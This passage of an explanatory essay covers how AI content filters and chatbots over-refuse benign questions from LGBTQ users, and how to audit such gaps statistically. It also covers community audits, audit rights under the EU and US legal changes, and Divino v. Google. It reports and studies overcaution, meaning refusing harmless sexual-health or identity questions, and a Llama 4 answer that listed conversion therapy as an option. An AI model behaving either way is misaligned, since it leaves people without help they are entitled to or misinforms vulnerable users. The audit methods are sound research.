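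GLAAD's best example is conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Its promoters often use phrases such as "unwanted same-sex attraction" to get around bans. According to GLAAD, these phrases are also among the most common searches by people struggling with their sexuality, so blocking them would cut off many of the people the ban is meant to protect. But answering can also be risky. When GLAAD asked Meta's Llama 4 about unwanted same-sex attraction in April 2025, the model listed conversion therapy among the approaches that some people explore. GLAAD wants models to answer such questions with the medical consensus, and notes that all major American medical and mental health organizations have condemned the practice.

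The opposing view is that a company shouldn't decide moral questions for everyone who uses its products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." OpenAI was not responding to GLAAD, but the concern applies. A handful of companies supply most chatbots, so one company's view of harm can affect hundreds of millions of people, including religious users who disagree with it. Also, if a company can hide content because it harms LGBTQ people, a later management, perhaps under government pressure, can hide LGBTQ content because it supposedly harms children. A narrow rule against helping with crimes gives management less discretion to do that.

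Separating facts from values resolves part of this dispute. Research can show whether conversion therapy works and what it does to people, and a chatbot that presents a discredited treatment as one option among many is misinforming its user. How someone should reconcile their faith with their sexuality is a question of values, which a chatbot can leave to the user while still reporting the evidence on the therapy.

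Rules based on intent or harm don't resolve every dispute. Parents who think a nine-year-old shouldn't read about same-sex couples mostly disagree with GLAAD about values, and no study will settle that. Topic bans have the same problem, because somebody has to choose the topics. Camdenton's filter also reflected a view of sexuality, and students couldn't see the reasoning behind it.

Some of GLAAD's proposals also conflict with each other. It wants moderation that recognizes reclaimed slurs, but Chance and colleagues' annotators judged the same post differently depending on who wrote it, and GLAAD doesn't want software to guess users' identities. Users could choose to tell the platform, though many would have good reasons not to. Human review can work for a removed post, which can wait a day, but a chatbot answers in seconds. Having a person read each sensitive conversation first would delay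 the reply and expose the disclosures that GLAAD wants to protect.

### When a topic ban is still defensible

A topic ban is easiest to justify when the subject has almost no benign use. Few subjects qualify, because even the worst crimes have survivors, investigators and historians who need to discuss them. Sexual content involving minors is probably the best example, but developers should prohibit producing that content rather than discussing child sexual abuse. A ban on the whole subject would stop a child from describing abuse by an uncle. A category with no benign use is usually a kind of output, and a rule that bans only that output is close to a harm-based rule.

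Extreme harm is a better justification for a broad ban. If one mistake could kill thousands of people, a good average isn't enough. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological threats, safe completion was as safe as refusal training and about half a point more helpful on the four-point scale. This suggests that a developer needn't refuse every question about viruses. But the judge still rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to these prompts moderately or highly harmful, though this was far better than o3's 42.7%. A developer could therefore reasonably refuse the most dangerous questions outright, even though some vaccine researchers will lose out. The set of refused questions should be small enough that a patient can still ask about a lab result.

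A product with a narrow purpose can also leave a subject out. A spelling app for six-year-olds doesn't need to explain trafficking, for example, and Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to respect an operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. The burden on the app's users is small because they rarely ask about trafficking and have little use for a detailed answer. The argument for leaving a subject out is weaker for products with a broader purpose or older users. It is weak for a general chatbot used by 16-year-olds, some of whom have nobody else to ask.

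Even the spelling app needs a plan for a child who types that someone is hurting them. It should tell the child that this isn't their fault and help them reach a safe adult, who may not be a parent, but it doesn't have to discuss abuse in depth. A ban that makes no exception for such a message is hard to defend in any product that lets children type freely.

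## How to audit a filter for unequal effects

The model that applies a harm-based rule may still react to a subject or a group's name, so the rule has to be tested to see whether it spreads the burden more evenly than a topic-level ban. Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot refuses harmless questions about sexual health more often when LGBTQ teenagers ask them than when straight teenagers do. It could test this in seven steps.

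1. Name the groups and the harm. "LGBTQ teenagers" may be too broad, since a chatbot could serve lesbian teenagers well and trans teenagers badly. The harm could be an outright refusal or an answer without the useful part. The auditor should choose before seeing any results, because the definition of a refusal can reverse a finding.
2. Collect benign requests that members of each group wrote. An auditor who invents them will miss how people really ask, such as a trafficking victim who never uses the word "trafficking". Youth groups could ask their members for questions they have asked or wanted to ask.
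3. Add harmful requests on the same subject, such as an adult asking how to keep a relationship with a 14-year-old secret. Without these, a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score.
4. Have several people from inside and outside the groups label each request as benign or harmful, without seeing the chatbot's reply. If insiders and outsiders disagree, the auditor should report the results under both sets of labels, because a majority vote would hide the smaller group's view.
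5. Run matched-pair tests. The auditor sends the same question from "a gay 16-year-old" and "a straight 16-year-old". This shows whether the chatbot reacts to the stated identity, but not whether it refuses the questions that gay teenagers ask most. The requests from step 2 are needed for that.
6. Compare false positives and missed harms. A group can fare worse on both.
7. Follow up with people whose requests the chatbot refused. A few days later, the auditor asks whether they rephrased the question, tried another source, talked to someone or gave up. Nobody should leave the study without an answer to a harmless question.

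Most published audits stop at step 6, and many skip step 2. Only the last step bears directly on whether people went without help.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose the chatbot refuses *x*₁ of *n*₁ benign requests from one group and *x*₂ of *n*₂ from the other. The false positive rates are *p*₁ = *x*₁ / *n*₁ and *p*₂ = *x*₂ / *n*₂, and there are two simple ways to compare them:

false-positive gap = *p*₁ − *p*₂

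rate ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₂

An auditor should report both the ratio and the difference between groups' refusal rates. Refusal rates of 0.2% and 0.1% have the same ratio as 40% and 20%, but the first gap affects one request in a thousand and the second affects one in five. The same formulas work for missed harms, with harmful requests in place of benign ones. For audits of many groups, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes two totals, one for false positives and one for missed harms, that each add up every group's distance from the overall rate. A total is useful for comparing two filters but doesn't show which group has the problem.

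Both measures need a confidence interval, a range that shows how much chance could have moved the result. For the rate ratio, the ends of the 95% interval are the ratio divided by *k* and the ratio multiplied by *k*, where

*k* = exp(1.96 × √(1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₂ − 1/*n*₂)).

If the chatbot refuses 46 of 1,140 questions from LGBTQ teenagers and 23 of 1,140 from straight teenagers, the refusal rate for LGBTQ teenagers is 2.0 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.3), a gap of 2.0 percentage points (0.6 to 3.4). This is good evidence of a difference, but the difference could be small or large.

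Matched pairs need another calculation, because only pairs with different outcomes show whether the identity cue matters. Suppose in 1,000 pairs, the chatbot refuses only the gay version 30 times, only the straight version 10 times and both versions 20 times. If the cue made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 audits. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared the 50 refusals of gay versions with the 30 refusals of straight versions would put the chance at about one in 45. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the differences between questions.

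### How many requests

The number of requests needed from each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so an audit of two groups with equal rates would wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so an audit would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. To tell a 2% refusal rate from a 4% one, the auditor needs

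7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.02² ≈ 1,140 requests per group.

When refusals are rarer, an audit needs far more requests. Telling a refusal rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% takes about 11,700 requests per group, even though the ratio is the same. Leading chatbots now refuse so few ordinary questions that a small audit will often find nothing, and its author should not report this as equal treatment.

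The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. Sending 114 questions ten times each produces 1,140 replies, but a single question that the chatbot tends to refuse can account for ten refusals. The same problem arises when an auditor inserts many group names into a few templates.

### When the filter gives a score

A classifier's false positive rate depends on its threshold, and different operators choose different thresholds. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, by Daniel Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw, proposes five measures that don't depend on the threshold. Three use the AUC, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 when the classifier ranks every pair correctly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The table shows the three AUCs for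 the word "gay" in two versions of Perspective, measured on template sentences.

| Measure | Toxic texts | Harmless texts | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | With the word | With the word | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| BPSN AUC | Without the word | With the word | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| BNSP AUC | With the word | Without the word | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for the reverse. "Positive" means toxic.)

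A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives, and a low BNSP AUC suggests missed harms. In the classifier's first version, a harmless sentence containing "gay" received a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without the word 43% of the time. The subgroup AUC did not reflect this problem, because the classifier was good at telling insults from harmless sentences when both contained the word.

The other two measures are average equality gaps, one for harmless texts and one for toxic texts. For harmless texts, the gap is

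P(a harmless text about the group outscores another harmless text) − ½.

The metric ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 is best. For "gay", it barely changed between the two versions, from 0.48 to 0.47. The sixth version still scored nearly every harmless sentence with the word above harmless sentences without it, though it scored fewer of them above toxic sentences than the earlier version did. An operator might have seen a big improvement with a high threshold but hardly any with a low one, which school districts have reason to choose.

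An operator that has already chosen a threshold should therefore report the false positive rate at that threshold as well. These measures also don't work for a chatbot that only answers or refuses, because it gives no score.

Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments. Raters labeled 450,000 comments by the groups they mentioned, so the data included phrases like "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity words would miss. Both versions performed worse on these comments than on the templates, and their performance varied more between groups. An audit that uses only templates can therefore make a filter look fairer than it is.

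### A four-fifths calculation

In the June 2026 audit of web text, LlamaGuard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The unflagged shares were 61.9% and 78.5%, a ratio of 0.79. This is just under four-fifths, so it would count as evidence of adverse impact under the EEOC's rule of thumb.

The figure proves little, because these are flag rates, not false positive rates. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of harmless sentences about either group and caught 90% of harmful ones would produce the same rates if 31% of the transgender sentences and 9% of the cisgender ones were harmful. Differences of that size do occur. In Borkan and colleagues' dataset, raters judged 28% of comments about homosexuality toxic, compared with 8% of all comments, so even a perfect classifier would have flagged the first set 3.5 times as often.

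The result also depends on the sample. The researchers reported using sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which raises the flagging rates. If both rates were a tenth as high in ordinary text, the filter would leave 96.2% and 97.9% unflagged, a ratio of 0.98. It would easily pass the four-fifths rule but still flag transgender mentions 1.8 times as often. An auditor can therefore make the same filter pass or fail by changing the sample. If the sample were benign texts drawn fairly from what each group writes or reads, the ratio of the flagging rates and the gap between them would be meaningful, and the four-fifths rule would add little.

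### Practical traps

An operator that audits its own logs usually doesn't know who sent a request. Software can guess the sender's group, but wrong guesses make gaps look smaller. Suppose the true refusal rates are 4% for Group A and 2% for everyone else, and only half of the people the software assigns to Group A belong there. The auditor will measure a rate of about 3% for Group A, and will need about 3,800 requests per group to detect the gap, instead of the 1,140 needed with correct guesses. A file of guesses about who is gay is also dangerous to keep. Volunteers can state their own identities and share their own requests, but people willing to do this may be more open about themselves than those who would be harmed most by exposure.

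Volunteers also need protection, because a question about an uncle's behavior can identify the person who asked it, even without a name. They should be able to reword or withdraw their requests. The auditor should delete the originals when the study ends and publish only totals for groups large enough to hide any individual.

Companies can change a chatbot without telling anyone, just as Perspective changed without notice to the researchers who relied on it. If an auditor tests one group's requests on Monday and the other's on Thursday, an update on Wednesday can look like discrimination. Alternating between the two groups' requests prevents this. The auditor should also record the date and version, rerun a fixed set of requests regularly, and keep some of them unpublished, since a developer could train its model to pass a public test.

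Errors by an automated judge can create a false gap in refusal rates between groups. Suppose a chatbot refuses 2% of questions from both LGBTQ and straight teenagers, but includes a helpline number more often in its answers to LGBTQ teenagers. If this leads the judge to misclassify 3% of the answers to LGBTQ teenagers as refusals, compared with 1% for straight teenagers, the audit will show refusal rates of about 5% and 3%. People should read a random sample of replies to each group, including replies that the judge classified as answers.

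Finally, an auditor who makes enough comparisons will find a gap by chance. Comparing 41 groups with one another, for example, takes 820 tests, and about 41 would be significant at the 5% level even if the chatbot treated everyone identically. The auditor should name the main comparison in advance or use a stricter significance level. With ten comparisons, a common correction lowers the level to 0.5%, which raises the sample needed in the earlier example from 1,140 to about 1,930 requests per group.

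### Audits led by the community

All of these calculations take the operator's rule as given. If a platform's policy classifies an image of a trans man's bare chest as sexually explicit, raters who follow the policy will label the image's removal correct. The audit will then record no false positive, although the rule itself may be the problem.

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a way to examine the rule. They ran a 90-minute workshop at EurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, where 16 queer participants audited four kinds of AI system: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a free chatbot that targets ads using what people tell it, a filter for sexually explicit images, and the paid labeling of hateful posts. Participants sorted the harms using four categories first developed for risks to children online: what a system produces or removes (content),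 the behavior it enables (conduct), the connections it makes or breaks (contact), and the terms it imposes on users (contract).

The group that examined the image filter thought the most important decision was how to define "sexually explicit", which was made before any software existed. It asked whose norms the definition reflected. It also noted that creators who can't find out why a post disappeared start to censor themselves, which a count of removals would not detect. The labeling group objected to forcing every post into "harmful" or "not harmful", because annotators who don't know queer culture may mark a drag performance or a health discussion as harmful. The therapy group also saw an argument in favor of chatbots, which may be worth their risks for someone with no safe access to a therapist.

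In all four cases, participants traced the harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected the data. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because every group had the same worksheet and guiding questions, as Pranav and colleagues acknowledge. The participants also worked in AI or AI policy, had only 30 minutes for the analysis, and examined general descriptions instead of actual products. Nobody ran a technical audit of the same systems, so the study, which the researchers call a proof of concept, can't show that the participants found anything a technical audit would have missed.

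A workshop like this can't estimate how often a filter makes mistakes, but it could improve an audit that does. It fits best at the beginning, when the auditor chooses which groups and harms to examine and writes the instructions for the people who label requests.

### Who can demand an audit

Anyone can send test questions to a public chatbot, but the operator controls the logs. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of the strongest rights to internal information. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year whether their services, including how they moderate content, threaten fundamental rights such as free expression and non-discrimination. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the law.

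Researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a large platform's internal data to study these risks. They must belong to a research organization and be independent of commercial interests. Users can't apply, but a platform that removes a user's post has to give a reason and hear an appeal. These legal duties don't cover school filters, and they cover a chatbot only if regulators treat it as a very large platform or search engine. A platform also can't share its users' sexual orientations if it never recorded them, so researchers would still need volunteers.

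In the United States, federal policy has moved away from disparate-impact liability since President Trump's April 2025 order against it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) argues that such liability violates equal treatment because it pushes organizations to adopt race-based policies to balance outcomes. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical account, the order also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift existing court orders based on disparate impact.

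Agencies have since gone further. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. The change most relevant to school filters came in July. *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reports that the department will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. The old rule covered race and national origin, so it would not have helped students whose schools blocked LGBTQ sites, but it might have applied to a filter that blocked far more pages in African American English. The health department has also dropped disparate impact (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

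There are also fewer people to investigate complaints of any kind. *Remedies Abandoned* (Walk, 2026), a Human Rights Watch report, found that the Education Department's civil rights office had closed 7 of its 12 regional offices and that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost about 75% of its attorneys.

The changes don't abolish the doctrine. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion leaves Title VII, private lawsuits and state-law claims in place. But according to the National Association of Realtors, the 2025 order also told the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact rules.

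Companies can still audit their filters, but some may hesitate. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion could make it harder for employers to decide whether to keep checking for unintended bias. The White House's objection applies much less to reducing wrongful blocks for everyone, since that doesn't require treating users differently by group.

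### Divino v. Google

The LGBTQ creators who sued over Restricted Mode filed *Divino v. Google* in August 2019, alleging that YouTube had restricted their videos or cut off advertising on them because of their identity. The plaintiffs, including Lindsay Amer, who makes Queer Kid Stuff, asked for more than $1 billion. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in 2022 that it had earlier dismissed their First Amendment claim because YouTube is not part of the government.

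Their claim under the Unruh Act, California's civil rights law for businesses, got further. The creators alleged that YouTube restricted some of their videos, even on subjects as innocuous as drinking tea, while leaving similar videos by others alone. The court called these allegations of intentional discrimination "very thin" but just sufficient (Goldman, 2022, *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube’s Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*). The claim still failed because Section 230 protects a platform's decisions about which users' videos to show. In January 2023, the court refused to reconsider that ruling (DeMarchi, 2023, *Divino Group LLC et al v. Google LLC et al*).

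The remaining claim was for breach of implied contract terms. By then YouTube's guidelines promised to apply its rules "to everyone equally", but YouTube had apparently added that line in 2021, two years after the creators sued (Goldman, 2023, *Court Finally Rejects “Discrimination” Lawsuit Against YouTube*). The court dismissed the case for good in July 2023.

A parallel suit by Black and Hispanic creators failed a month later. Reuters' *YouTube defeats racial bias lawsuit by Black, Hispanic content creators* (2023) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found it plausible that YouTube's algorithm could discriminate by race, but said the plaintiffs "do not come close" to suggesting it had discriminated against them.

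Eric Goldman, a law professor, warns that plaintiffs can always find inconsistencies on a site as large as YouTube because some mistakes are inevitable, and he wants courts to reject hand-picked examples. His criticism of anecdotes is fair, but a properly sampled audit would answer it. The creators didn't have the data for such an audit, and both cases ended before trial, where they might have presented one. Even a perfect audit would not have overcome Section 230, and unequal effects alone would not have proved that YouTube discriminated on purpose.

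Students at public schools are in a stronger position because school districts are part of the government. The First Amendment applies to districts, so Jane Doe was able to win a court order against Camdenton's filter. Public records laws apply to them too, which is how The Markup got logs from 16 districts.
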